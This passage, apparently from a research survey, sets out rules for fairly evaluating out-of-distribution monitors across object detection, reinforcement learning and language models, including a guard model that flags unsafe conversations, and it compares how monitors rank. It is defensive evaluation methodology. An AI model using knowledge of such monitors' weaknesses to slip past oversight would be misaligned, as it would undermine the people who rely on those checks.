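The same rules for a fair test apply to other tasks. Researchers should keep the test outliers out of tuning, set thresholds without them, run every monitor on the same network and publish results for each kind of outlier. MOOD follows the strictest version of the tuning rule, since it sets the weight of the OOD scores using only familiar conversations. Checking the outliers for familiar content is as necessary for boxes and conversations as for whole images.

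Other choices depend on the task:

| Choice | Object detection | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a verdict | Each box | Each time step | Each conversation |
| What the monitor should flag | Boxes on unknown objects | Steps after a fault begins | Unsafe conversations |
| Source of test cases | Images checked object by object | Faults introduced live if they alter behaviour | Failures withheld from training |
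| Control for false cues | Boxes on empty background | The same step of a normal flight | Harmless but unfamiliar conversations |
| Measure to add | Unknown recall | Delay at a fixed false alarm rate | False alarms on those conversations |

Monitor rankings do not transfer between tasks. The Mahalanobis distance, which appears in all three benchmarks, had the lowest AUROC of any monitor on PASCAL VOC boxes until Lee, Park and Kang adapted it. It came sixth of eight on the lander and was the most useful single addition to MOOD's guard model.
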